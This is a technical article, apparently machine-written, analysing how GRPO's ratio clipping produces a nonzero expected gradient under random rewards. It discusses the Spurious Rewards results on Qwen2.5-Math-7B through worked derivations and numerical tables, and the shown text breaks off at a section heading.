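# Clipping bias in GRPO under random rewards

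## GRPO, ratio clipping and the random-reward result

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, used mostly on mathematics and other tasks where software can check an answer. Each round of training compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more probable. A safeguard called clipping switches off the training signal for a word once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the reward pushes it.

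Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, gained more than 20 percentage points on a standard test when GRPO rewarded its answers by coin flip. Coin flips carry no information about which answers are right, and the updates they cause should cancel on average. One proposed explanation is that clipping removes some updates but not their opposites, leaving a remainder that favours words the model already rated as likely. This remainder, called clipping bias, is the expected gradient with clipping minus the expected gradient without it. Researchers disagree about whether clipping bias accounts for the gains.

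### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from that distribution. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and adjusts its parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable.

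In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a checker, which compares the trained model's final answer to each training problem with a known answer. The reward is usually 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise, as defined in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

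*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less memory-intensive variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO uses an extra network, called a value function, to estimate the expected reward, and compares each answer's actual reward with that estimate. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, GRPO therefore keeps two sets of model weights in memory where PPO keeps three. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per question, because it scores each answer relative to the rest of its group.

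### One iteration of GRPO

An iteration runs in this order:

1. The algorithm keeps a fixed copy of the current model, the old policy π_old, and samples G complete answers from it for each prompt in a batch. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. The checker gives every rollout i a reward r_i.
3. The algorithm turns rewards into advantages. The advantage of rollout i is A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards), and every token in the rollout shares it.
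4. The algorithm splits the rollouts into minibatches.
5. For each minibatch in turn, it computes a gradient and updates the model. After the last minibatch the updated model becomes the new π_old, and sampling starts again.

Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts earn a reward. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the rewarded rollouts and −1 for the rest. If only 1 of 16 earns a reward, that rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the other fifteen gets about −0.26. The advantages sum to zero in both cases. When all rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, the advantages are set to zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

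Steps 4 and 5 create a mismatch. The rollouts all come from π_old, but from the second minibatch onward the model under training is no longer π_old. GRPO keeps track of the difference, token by token, with the ratio

R = π_θ(token | prompt and preceding tokens) / π_old(token | prompt and preceding tokens),

where π_θ is the model at its current parameters θ. At the first minibatch R equals 1 for every token. It drifts away from 1 as updates accumulate. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token is now 10% more probable than when the old policy produced it.

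### The clipped objective

Without any safeguard, GRPO would maximise the average of R·A over all tokens. The gradient for one token would then be A·∇R, which raises the token's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. The actual objective for each token is

min( R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is R itself inside the interval and the nearest endpoint outside it. GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and over the rollouts of the group. The standard version also subtracts a penalty on the distance from a fixed reference model, the KL penalty.

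The clip comes from PPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch of data so that they could collect less of it. Ordinary policy-gradient methods take one step per batch, and Schulman and colleagues observed that repeated steps on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates". An earlier method, trust region policy optimization, prevented this by explicitly limiting how far the policy could move, but it was complicated to implement, and clipping was a simpler substitute. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39. The second average is negative because the unclipped version failed badly on one task.

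What the clip does to the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage as well as on the ratio:

| | R below 1 − ε | R between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | R above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | A·∇R | A·∇R | 0 |
| A negative | 0 | A·∇R | A·∇R |

The zero at the top right is clip-high, where the token's probability has already risen by a factor of 1 + ε and a positive advantage would raise it further. The zero at the bottom left is clip-low, where the probability has already fallen to 1 − ε times its old value and a negative advantage would lower it further. In the other two corners the ratio has moved against the advantage, and the gradient that would bring it back is kept. Schulman and colleagues designed the objective to leave out a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

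The clip removes a token's gradient once the advantage has pushed its ratio R past 1 − ε or 1 + ε, but it does not keep R inside that interval. Take a token with an old probability of 0.40 and ε = 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.32 to 0.48. If the advantage is positive, one large step can raise the probability from 0.47 to 0.52, because the algorithm evaluates the clip before the step and never checks the result. Above 0.48 the token's own gradient is zero, so it neither raises the probability further nor brings it back down. Updates for other tokens can still move it further out, because all tokens share the same parameters. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the clip as removing an incentive, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says that it only approximates a trust region. A clipping bias can therefore arise only from the gradients that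 the clip removes.

"Asymmetric" has two meanings in the literature on clipping. The first is the unequal effect that equal thresholds have on different tokens, which is the basis of the clipping-bias account. Shao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 on each side. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because that would require a probability of 1.08, whereas a token at 0.01 reaches it by rising to 0.012. The second meaning is a deliberate choice of two different thresholds, ε_low and ε_high. DAPO, a 2025 training system, uses such a scheme, called Clip-Higher, because the upper threshold was limiting probability increases for unlikely tokens in its developers' runs with true rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by a member of the *Spurious Rewards* team, quotes the DAPO developers'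 reasoning as the starting point for the clipping explanation of random rewards.

### Random rewards

A random reward is 1 with a fixed probability γ and 0 otherwise, independently of the answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses this definition with γ = 0.5, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats random rewards as the standard example of a spurious reward, meaning any reward that does not track correctness.

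The rest of the iteration is unchanged. GRPO still computes a mean, a standard deviation and an advantage for every rollout, and the advantages are as large as they would be with real rewards. Two rollouts with identical text can receive advantages of +1 and −1. Each batch therefore still moves the model, but without clipping these movements should average to zero, because a rollout's expected advantage is zero whatever it contains. The model should then drift in no consistent direction.

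GRPO centres rewards on the group mean, so when rewards are random it penalises correct answers as often and as strongly as it rewards them. Shao and colleagues are therefore right to reject the explanation that random rewards work by reinforcing the correct answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gives about half the time.

Other spurious rewards are less puzzling because they depend on what the model wrote. One reward in *Spurious Rewards* goes to any answer inside a LaTeX box, the usual format for a final answer. Another goes only to answers that match a wrong label, but many wrong labels are numerically close to the right answer, so this reward may still favour mostly sound reasoning. Interconnects notes that the random reward is the only one in the set whose advantages are independent of the model's text. This makes it the cleanest case for studying the algorithm's own effect.

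### The result to explain

The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of them before training. After 300 training steps with coin-flip rewards (γ = 0.5), Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 21.4 percentage points. True rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, labels from a majority vote among the model's own answers by 27.1, and the wrong labels by 24.1. The format reward, which taught the model to present its answer properly, raised it by 13.8 points, less than the random rewards did.

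The random-reward run also took longer to improve than the others. At step 150 it had reached 65.0%, compared with 78.2% for true rewards. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. True rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected. Most models from other families gained little or nothing from spurious rewards.

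Shao and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Each batch held 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts. Each gradient update used 128 rollouts, so there were eight updates per batch. Clipping can occur only in the last seven, because R = 1 everywhere in the first. If one training step means one such batch, as the paper's description of the old policy suggests, 300 steps amount to 2,400 updates. The learning rate was constant at 5 × 10⁻⁷. How often clipping can occur depends directly on how far this small learning rate lets the ratio move in seven updates.

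They also set the KL penalty to zero, partly because it would have confounded their analysis. The penalty systematically pulls the trained model toward the reference model whatever the rewards are, so including it would have added a second possible source of drift under random rewards to the objective.

The gain did not depend on γ being 0.5. Shao and colleagues repeated the training with γ = 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. All the nonzero values eventually improved MATH-500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds and after some initial fluctuation. With γ = 0, training had no effect because all rewards are 0, so all advantages are 0 and there is no gradient.

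The run with γ = 0.001 produced a gain of normal size, which does not fit well with an explanation based entirely on clipping. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing any reward. A batch of 64 prompts will contain about one group with a nonzero advantage on average, and more than a third of batches will contain none. If the rollouts of the one active group are all in the same minibatch, no other gradient in that batch has changed the model before they are processed. Their ratios are then still 1, apart from the effect of momentum left over in the optimiser, so clipping would almost never occur. It could occur more often if the implementation splits a group's rollouts across minibatches, or if a batch contains two or more active groups.

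### From conjecture to stated finding

The claim about clipping grew firmer over nine months. The first public release, on 27 May 2025, had smaller gains, which the newsletter Interconnects lists as 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for true ones. A caption reproduced in *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore's summary of the work, gives 150 training steps for that version. The shorter run explains the smaller random-reward gain, which is 15.6 points at step 150 in the later data, but not the smaller true-reward gain, which is already 28.8 points at that step. The Interconnects post reported that switching off clipping had removed the random-reward effect, as the team had hoped. It called the results "a strong series of facts" on how reinforcement-learning algorithms can interact with a model's earlier training, though not conclusive evidence of what the Qwen models had been trained to do.

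The full paper followed on 12 June 2025. Its abstract left the exact mechanism to future work and did not mention clipping. An appendix derived the bias under a heading beginning with "Conjecture". The paper was inconsistent about how certain the clipping explanation was. The same appendix ended with the claim that clipping "provides a meaningful training signal", while the main text allowed that other factors might contribute.

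Shao and colleagues revised *Spurious Rewards* on 25 February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. The main numbers are unchanged, but the researchers replaced the abstract's sentence about future work. They now write that, to explain the random-reward gains, "we show that GRPO exhibits a clipping bias". They add that this bias can amplify behaviours the model already favoured after its original training. The conference's plain-language summary makes the stronger claim that the bias explains the result.

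These wordings combine three claims that need different kinds of support. The first, that clipping makes the expected gradient nonzero, can be shown with algebra. The second, that the resulting push favours likely tokens, depends on how ratios move during training. The third, that the push produced a gain of 21.4 points, is a causal claim about particular runs. It could be false even if the first two are true, because the bias could exist but be too small to explain the gain.

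## How clipping makes the expected update nonzero

A few lines of algebra prove that clipping makes the expected gradient nonzero under random rewards. The proof assumes that training makes several updates per batch and uses each rollout only once. Shao and colleagues derived the bias for a single sampled token in the appendix to their 2025 paper. Averaging their result over all the tokens the old policy could have sampled at a position gives a shorter formula that shows more clearly how the bias changes the probabilities.

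### Why the updates cancel without clipping

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero and dividing them all by the same standard deviation does not change that. For a group of G rollouts,

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_G = 0.

The advantages in a group add up to zero for any rewards, including true ones. With random rewards, each rollout's reward is an independent draw with the same probability γ, so all G advantages have the same expected value. These expected values also add up to zero, so each must be zero, giving E[A] = 0. The draws don't depend on the text, so the expected advantage is zero for any particular rollout, whether it is correct or wrong, long or short. With true rewards, a correct rollout has a positive advantage in every group that also contains a wrong one.

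The unclipped gradient for one token is A·∇R. If A is independent of R and of its gradient, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[A·∇R] = E[A]·E[∇R] = 0.

GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. This weight depends on the text, not the reward, so it belongs with the second factor, and the product is still zero.

This rules out the idea that random rewards work because they mostly fall on good answers. Shao and colleagues called one version of that idea "intuitive (but inaccurate)" in their slides. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although nothing runs the code, and those answers are correct more often than the others. Because code answers are more common, they receive more of the random rewards than answers in plain language do. But they also make up more of the answers that get no reward, and GRPO penalizes those.

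The advantages cancel on average even when the numbers of rewards and penalties differ. Suppose that 65% of rollouts contain code and that exactly one rollout in a group of 16 earns a reward. The rewarded rollout has an advantage of 3.87 and a 65% chance of containing code, so it adds an average of 2.52 to the total advantage of rollouts with code. Of the other 15 rollouts, an average of 9.75 contain code, each with an advantage of −0.258, which subtracts 2.52 from the total. The same calculation gives an average total of zero for correct answers.

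The idea would fail even if GRPO did not subtract the mean. Imagine that the algorithm multiplied R by the raw reward of 1 or 0. A token that the old policy draws with probability 0.9 would then appear in rewarded rollouts nine times as often as a token with probability 0.1. However, R has the old probability in its denominator, so each appearance of the likelier token counts for only a ninth as much. The average over all tokens a at a position is

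Σ π_old(a) · ∇π_θ(a) / π_old(a) = ∇ Σ π_θ(a) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities at a position always sum to 1. Frequent behaviour gets no advantage from being frequent. (With raw rewards, GRPO's division by length would disturb this cancellation and favour tokens that lead to short answers. Centred rewards remove that effect too.)

### The four cases

Clipping prevents the cancellation because its effect at a given ratio R depends on the sign of the advantage A. It removes the gradient when A is positive and R is above 1 + ε, or when A is negative and R is below 1 − ε. Otherwise, the gradient is still A·∇R.

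The 2025 text of *Spurious Rewards* misprints the condition for the last of these cases as R < 1 − ε instead of R > 1 − ε. As printed, the condition would assign two different gradients to the same case and leave the gradient unspecified for a negative advantage at a higher ratio. The paper states the inequality correctly where it treats negative advantages separately, and its final result depends on the correct version. It also sets the gradient to zero at the two endpoints, where the clipped objective has a corner and no derivative, but a ratio will almost never equal either endpoint exactly.

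Now fix the token and its ratio, and average over the random reward. Let

μ = E[max(A, 0)],

which is the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of the positive ones. Because E[A] = 0, the negative advantages must balance the positive ones, so E[min(A, 0)] = −μ. The distribution of advantages need not be symmetric for this, as the group with a single reward shows.

| Ratio | Average from A > 0 | Average from A < 0 | Total |
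|---|---|---|---|
| R below 1 − ε | +μ∇R | 0 | +μ∇R |
| R between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | +μ∇R | −μ∇R | 0 |
| R above 1 + ε | 0 | −μ∇R | −μ∇R |

The expected gradient without clipping is zero, so the last column is the clipping bias. Training moves the parameters along the gradient, and a step along ∇R raises the token's probability. The bias therefore raises the token's probability when it has fallen below 1 − ε times its old value, and lowers it when it has risen above 1 + ε times that value.

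Suppose the reward is a coin flip, ε = 0.2, and a token has R = 1.3. If the rollout earns the reward, clipping removes the token's gradient, but if it doesn't, the full penalty lowers the token's probability. The token therefore loses probability on average, even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

The objective shows the same thing. With R fixed, the average of the clipped objective over random advantages is

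Under random rewards, the advantage A has mean zero whatever the response, so without clipping the expected update is zero. With clipping, if we treat the probability ratio R between the new and old policies as fixed, the expected objective for a token is

E[ min( R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ] = −μ × (distance from R to the interval [1 − ε, 1 + ε]),

where ε is the clipping threshold and μ = E[max(A, 0)]. This is zero when R is inside the interval and decreases linearly as R moves outside it, so the expected update outside the interval is nonzero and pushes R back toward it.

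In the example with R = 1.3 and advantages of +1 and −1, the two values are 1.2 and −1.3. Their average is −0.05, which is minus one half (the value of μ here) times the distance of 0.1 between R and the upper clipping limit. On average, then, clipping under random rewards penalizes the policy for moving too far from the old policy. Unlike the KL penalty that Shao and colleagues switched off, which pulls the policy toward a fixed reference model, this penalty pulls it toward the policy that sampled the current batch and disappears whenever the ratios are inside the interval.

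The penalty is zero, its minimum, for every policy whose ratios all lie inside the interval, including the old policy. An algorithm that followed the exact average gradient, rather than an estimate from samples, would therefore start at R = 1 and stay there. In real training, bias can arise only after noise from individual batches moves ratios outside the interval, so the size of the bias depends on how noisy the updates are.

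### What the bias does at one position

The expected update at a position is an average over all possible next tokens, with each token's contribution weighted by its probability under the old policy, π_old(a). Since ∇R = ∇π_θ(a)/π_old(a), this weight cancels the denominator and leaves ∇π_θ(a).

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, gave names to the tokens outside the interval. X is the set of tokens with a ratio below 1 − ε, which have fallen too far, and Y is the set with a ratio above 1 + ε, which have risen too far. If π(X) and π(Y) stand for the total current probability of each set, the bias at the position is

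μ · ( ∇π(X) − ∇π(Y) ).

Both sets are fixed when the gradient is computed. The algorithm uses the current ratios to determine which tokens are outside the interval, then differentiates only their probabilities. Like Park and colleagues, the formula also assumes that all rollouts are equally long, because GRPO's division by length would otherwise give slightly different weights to different tokens. Park and colleagues use μ for the average of the positive advantages alone and ν for the probability of getting one, so the μ of Shao and colleagues is μν in Park and colleagues' notation.

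Because π_old cancels, rare tokens count fully in the average. A token with an old probability of 0.001 appears in one draw out of a thousand, but when it appears, its gradient is a thousand times ∇π_θ. A single minibatch contains very few such tokens, so the average is a poor guide to how one update affects any one of them.

The table below applies the formula to a position with three possible tokens, using ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.48. The last column gives the push on each token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), treating the three logits as free parameters.

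| Token | Old probability | Interval | Current probability | Set | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.72 | neither | −0.007 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.15 | X | +0.071 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.13 | Y | −0.064 |

The expected update raises the probability of token b, which has fallen too far, and lowers that of token c, which has risen too far. The probability of token a, the most likely of the three, falls only slightly.

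The result for token a changes if only one of the others is outside its interval. Suppose the current probabilities of a, b and c are 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13. Only c is outside, and the push on its logit is negative, while a's logit gets +0.044 and b's gets +0.011. If the probabilities are instead 0.77, 0.14 and 0.09, only b is outside. The push on b's logit is positive, and most of the offsetting decrease falls on a's logit, which gets −0.052. The push on the most likely token can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which other tokens are outside their intervals and on which side.

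Shao and colleagues wrote that the bias "discourages the model from leaving the clipping region". That is a fair description of the average penalty, although the penalty is zero until a ratio has left the region. Whether the penalty favors likely tokens also depends on which tokens tend to leave the region and in what direction. Both depend on how training moves the ratios.

With coin-flip rewards, the clip removes the gradient for about half of the sampled tokens whose probability ratios are outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. These are the tokens above the interval with positive advantages and the tokens below it with negative advantages. The clip fraction, the share of all sampled tokens whose gradient the clip removes, is therefore about half the share of sampled tokens outside the interval. A low clip fraction in such a run means that few sampled tokens were subject to the bias.

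### The need for several updates per batch

If the algorithm makes a single update per batch, every ratio is still 1 when it computes the gradient, and the bias is exactly zero for any ε. Shao and colleagues used this to build control runs without clipping.

In their standard setup, Shao and colleagues make eight updates per batch, each on 128 rollouts, which uses the whole batch exactly once. This count depends on reading the minibatch size of 128 as a number of rollouts, as the 2025 text defines it in one place. The appendix notation defines it as a number of prompts, but a batch has only 64 prompts. Shao and colleagues also state that their single-update runs made eight times fewer gradient updates, which agrees with the count.

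### The need for fresh rollouts

The derivation averaged over the advantage A while holding the ratio R fixed, which is valid only if A is independent of R. Random rewards are independent of the text, but not necessarily of the ratio, because the ratio depends on updates that earlier rewards caused.

The independence is exact when the algorithm uses each rollout once and keeps each group in a single minibatch. By the fifth minibatch, for example, the model has responded to the rewards in the first four, and the optimizer's momentum reflects earlier batches, but the fifth minibatch's rewards are separate draws that have not yet affected anything. Shao and colleagues use minibatches of 128 rollouts, each of which holds exactly eight groups of 16, so their setup satisfies this condition if their implementation does not shuffle individual rollouts.

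The same condition limits how the ratios in a fresh minibatch can move. No update has yet used these rollouts, or any others from the same prompts, so their ratios have changed only because training on other prompts altered shared parameters. The bias on fresh rollouts therefore depends entirely on this spillover. Park and colleagues prove their theorems for a tabular policy, in which every context has its own logits. Such a policy has no spillover, so a ratio can move only at a context on which the policy has already trained.

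If an implementation shuffles individual rollouts, a group can be split across several minibatches. The group's advantages still sum to zero, so a positive sum in the earlier minibatches implies a negative sum in the later ones. Any two advantages in a group have a correlation of −1/(G − 1), or about −0.07 for 16 rollouts. Updates on the earlier rollouts have already changed the model, so the advantage A and the probability ratio R are slightly dependent in the later ones.

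With coin-flip rewards this is a small correction. The later rollouts of a group all have the same slightly shifted expected advantage regardless of their text, so their unclipped gradients still cancel apart from the length weighting, but μ now differs slightly between positive and negative advantages. The correction is large when rewards are rare. Once a group's only rewarded rollout has been processed, all the remaining ones must have negative advantages, and only clip-low can remove their gradients.

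Independence fails altogether when the algorithm makes several passes over the same rollouts, as PPO was designed to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* includes a formula for the ratio after one step on a set of samples. For step size η it is approximately

log R ≈ η · (A(token) − m) − η²s²/2,

where A(token) is the token's combined advantage from all the samples in which it appeared, and m and s² are the mean and variance of that quantity over the tokens at the position. On the second pass, then, a token with a positive advantage tends to have a high ratio because of that very advantage.

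Reusing the same samples for a second pass gives a nonzero average gradient even without clipping. Take a token with an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and suppose the first pass moves its probability to 0.11 or 0.09, respectively. The unclipped gradient on its logit is A·π_θ(1 − π_θ)/π_old, which on the second pass is +0.979 in the first case and −0.819 in the second, for an average of +0.08. For a token with an old probability of 0.90 that moves to 0.91 or 0.89, the gradients are +0.091 and −0.109, for an average of about −0.009. In this example, reuse on average raises the unlikely token's probability and lowers the likely one's, which is the opposite of what the clipping explanation requires.

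Reusing rollouts also removes most of the push back toward the interval. That push comes from tokens with a high ratio and a negative advantage, or a low ratio and a positive one. These combinations are uncommon on a second pass because tokens with high ratios mostly have positive advantages. Clipping stops the gradients of those positive-advantage tokens but does not push their ratios back. The formula with X and Y therefore does not apply to runs that train on each rollout several times.

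### How large μ is

The bias is proportional to μ, and μ depends on how often the random reward comes up. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derived the total size of the advantages in a group. If a share p of the rollouts earns a reward,

|A_1| + |A_2| + … + |A_G| = 2G·√(p(1 − p)).

The total absolute advantage in a group of G rollouts is 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of rollouts that earn a reward. This formula was derived to show that GRPO gives the most weight to questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. For a given G, it depends only on how many rollouts earn a reward, so it also holds when rewards are random. Positive advantages make up half of the total, so their sum divided by G is √(p(1 − p)). The quantity μ is the expected value of √(p(1 − p)) when each rollout earns a reward with probability γ. For γ = 0.5,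 *Exploration vs Exploitation* gives an exact sum for the average of |A|, and μ is half of it.

The formula gives these values for groups of 16:

| γ | Groups with nonzero advantages | μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 99.7% | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.004 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

The largest possible value of μ is 0.5, for a group in which exactly half the rollouts earn a reward. Coin-flip rewards come close to this. These values depend on dividing by the standard deviation, which Park and colleagues don't do. Without that division, μ equals γ(1 − γ)(1 − 1/G), or about 0.23 for γ = 0.5 and 0.0009 for γ = 0.001.

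μ is about 125 times smaller at γ = 0.001 than at γ = 0.5. If the same tokens were outside the interval in both runs, and the optimiser took plain gradient steps, the bias would also be about 125 times weaker at γ = 0.001. But Shao and colleagues found gains of similar size for every nonzero γ within the roughly 250 training steps they plotted. If the gain had built up in proportion to the bias, it would have needed far more steps at γ = 0.001.

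A small μ does not by itself mean slow training, because the optimiser rescales the gradients. According to Park and colleagues, GRPO training typically uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so if every gradient became 125 times smaller, the steps would stay nearly the same size.

But Adam rescales the noise along with the bias, so the effect of the bias depends on its size relative to the noise. The typical size of the random gradients is roughly proportional to the root mean square of A. This is almost exactly 1 at γ = 0.5 but about 0.126 at γ = 0.001, because only 1.6% of groups there have any nonzero advantages. Dividing μ by these values gives 0.48 and 0.031, so with Adam the bias would be about 16 times weaker at γ = 0.001 than at γ = 0.5, again assuming that equally many tokens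 are outside the interval.

That assumption is doubtful. Adam would take larger steps after each rare reward, which would move the ratios further from 1. But only about 27% of batches contain a second group with nonzero advantages, whose gradients the clip could then remove.

Adam could in principle also reverse the direction of the bias, since it rescales each parameter's update separately. Park and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with true rewards. They made one AdamW update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and then made the second update on the same data in four ways: without clipping, with clip-low only, with clip-high only, and with both. For each version they measured policy entropy, which is higher when the next-token probabilities are more spread out.

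Clip-high lowered entropy by 0.0015 to 0.0016, and clip-low raised it by 0.0005 to 0.0006. Using both left entropy about 0.0009 lower than using neither. Park and colleagues calculated the same signs for plain gradient steps, so at least in this test, both effects kept their direction under Adam. The test covers a single update, and because it used true rewards, it cannot show how strong the effects are when nearly all advantages are zero.

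At γ = 0.001, Adam could also cause drift that has nothing to do with clipping. With coin-flip rewards, every set of advantages is exactly as likely as the same set with all signs reversed, so when clipping is off, the current gradient and its contribution to Adam's step both average to zero. Rare rewards instead produce a few large positive advantages and many small negative ones. Adam shrinks large gradients by more than small ones, so a gradient that averages to zero can then produce a step that does not. The effect is probably small, because Adam measures the typical gradient size over many updates.

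Even allowing for Adam, the result at γ = 0.001 is hard to reconcile with a gain that grows with μ. It would make more sense if a very weak push were enough, or if the gain did not need clipping at all. Shao and colleagues described the runs with different γ as improving after a "period of random walk", which would fit an explanation based on noise. But they also found that accuracy stayed high once it had risen, and we would not expect an undirected walk to stop there. The clip fraction of the γ = 0.001 run would be the most useful number, because if clipping removed almost no gradients in that run, it cannot have produced the gain.

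## Why the bias favours tokens that are already likely

Clipping bias raises the probability of tokens that have fallen too far and lowers the probability of tokens that have risen too far, regardless of how likely they were to begin with. It favours likely tokens indirectly, because the tokens that rise too far are mostly unlikely ones. When the bias lowers them, most of the probability they lose goes to the head token, the token that holds most of the probability at that position.

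### The condition for the head token to gain

Treat the logits at one position as free parameters. In a softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, raising one token's logit lowers the probabilities of all the others by the same percentage. For a set S that does not contain token h, the derivative of π(S) with respect to h's logit is −π(h)·π(S). Substituting this into the bias formula μ(∇π(X) − ∇π(Y)) gives the push on the logit of any token h that is still inside its interval:

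μ · π(h) · ( π(Y) − π(X) ).

All the probabilities are current ones, so a token inside its interval gains when the tokens in Y, which have risen too far, hold more probability than the tokens in X, which have fallen too far. The gain is proportional to π(h), so it is largest for the most likely token. A head token at 0.90 gains 18 times as much as a token at 0.05.

The bias favours the head token only if that token stays inside its own interval and π(Y) exceeds π(X) on average.

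### Why the head token stays inside its interval

A token cannot reach the upper threshold if its old probability is above 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.833 at ε = 0.2, because the threshold is then greater than 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token at 0.85, whose upper threshold would be 1.02.

*Spurious Rewards* concludes that the bias on the token with probability 0.85 can only be zero or positive, so the token's probability increases. The token's own term in the formula is never negative, but it is zero unless the token's probability has dropped below 0.68. High-probability tokens rarely drop that far. They usually gain probability through the softmax, when clipping pushes other tokens down, and the paper's argument omits this step.

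The softmax also keeps the head token's ratio close to 1. A small change d in the logit of a token with probability π changes its log-ratio by about (1 − π)·d, which is 0.1d for a token at 0.90 and 0.99d for a token at 0.01. The table shows how much a token's logit must change, with the other logits fixed, for its ratio to reach each clipping threshold at ε = 0.2.

| Old probability | Rise needed to reach R = 1.2 | Fall needed to reach R = 0.8 |
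|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.184 | 0.225 |
| 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 0.80 | 1.792 | 0.811 |
| 0.90 | impossible | 1.253 |

A token with probability 0.90 has to fall more than five times as far as one with probability 0.01 to leave its clipping interval. Noise just strong enough to push unlikely tokens out of their intervals will therefore leave the likely token well inside its own.

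This comparison assumes that noise moves all logits by similar amounts. That is plausible for fresh rollouts, whose ratios move only through shared parameters, but it depends on how transformers behave and does not follow from the softmax.

The rows for 0.01 and 0.10 are almost the same. The bias depends on whether a token is dominant, but hardly on whether it is unlikely or very unlikely.

### Why risen tokens outweigh fallen ones

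For an unlikely token, the upper threshold is closer than the lower one. Changes in the logits shift the logarithm of the ratio, and on that scale the upper threshold (log 1.2) is 0.182 away and the lower one (log 0.8) is 0.223 away. Noise can therefore be strong enough to put tokens in Y but too weak to put any in X.

When noise is strong enough to push probability ratios past both thresholds, the tokens' current probabilities matter. Tokens in Y have just gained probability and tokens in X have just lost it. If two tokens started at the same probability p and are now at the upper and lower thresholds, their probabilities are 1.2p and 0.8p, so π(Y) − π(X) is 0.4p. Raising the upper threshold to 1.25 would put both thresholds at the same log distance from 1, because 1.25 is 1/0.8. The head token would still gain once both tokens had crossed, because their probabilities at the thresholds would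 be 1.25p and 0.8p.

A constructed example shows both effects. Tokens a, b and c have old probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and ε is 0.2. Noise from earlier updates raises b's logit and lowers c's by the same amount.

| | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio after a logit change of ±0.20 | 0.998 | 1.219 | 0.817 |
| Push on logit | +0.055μ | −0.057μ | +0.002μ |
| Ratio after a logit change of ±0.25 | 0.997 | 1.280 | 0.776 |
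| Push on logit | +0.023μ | −0.062μ | +0.040μ |

With changes of 0.20, only b is outside its interval. The bias lowers b, and nearly all of the offsetting increase goes to a. With changes of 0.25, c has also fallen below its interval, so the bias raises it. Token a still gains, because b's probability is now 0.064 and c's is only 0.039.

In both rows, b and c move in opposite directions. If both instead rise by 0.25, the push on a is +0.109μ, and if both fall by 0.25, it is −0.073μ. The head token can therefore lose probability in a particular case, but the average push over the four combinations of up and down is +0.020μ.

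The upward push on the head token also weakens as its probability rises, because less probability remains on the other tokens. With old probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, logit changes of ±0.20 push the head token up by only 0.006μ, about a ninth of the push when its old probability is 0.90.

The noise alone slightly lowers the head token's average probability. Equal rises and falls in an unlikely token's logit increase that token's average probability, because a rise increases the exponential of the logit by more than an equal fall decreases it. Over the four combinations with changes of 0.25, a's average probability drops from 0.900 to 0.897 before the clipping bias is included. The policy becomes more concentrated only if clipping outweighs this drop.

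### The argument from absolute headroom

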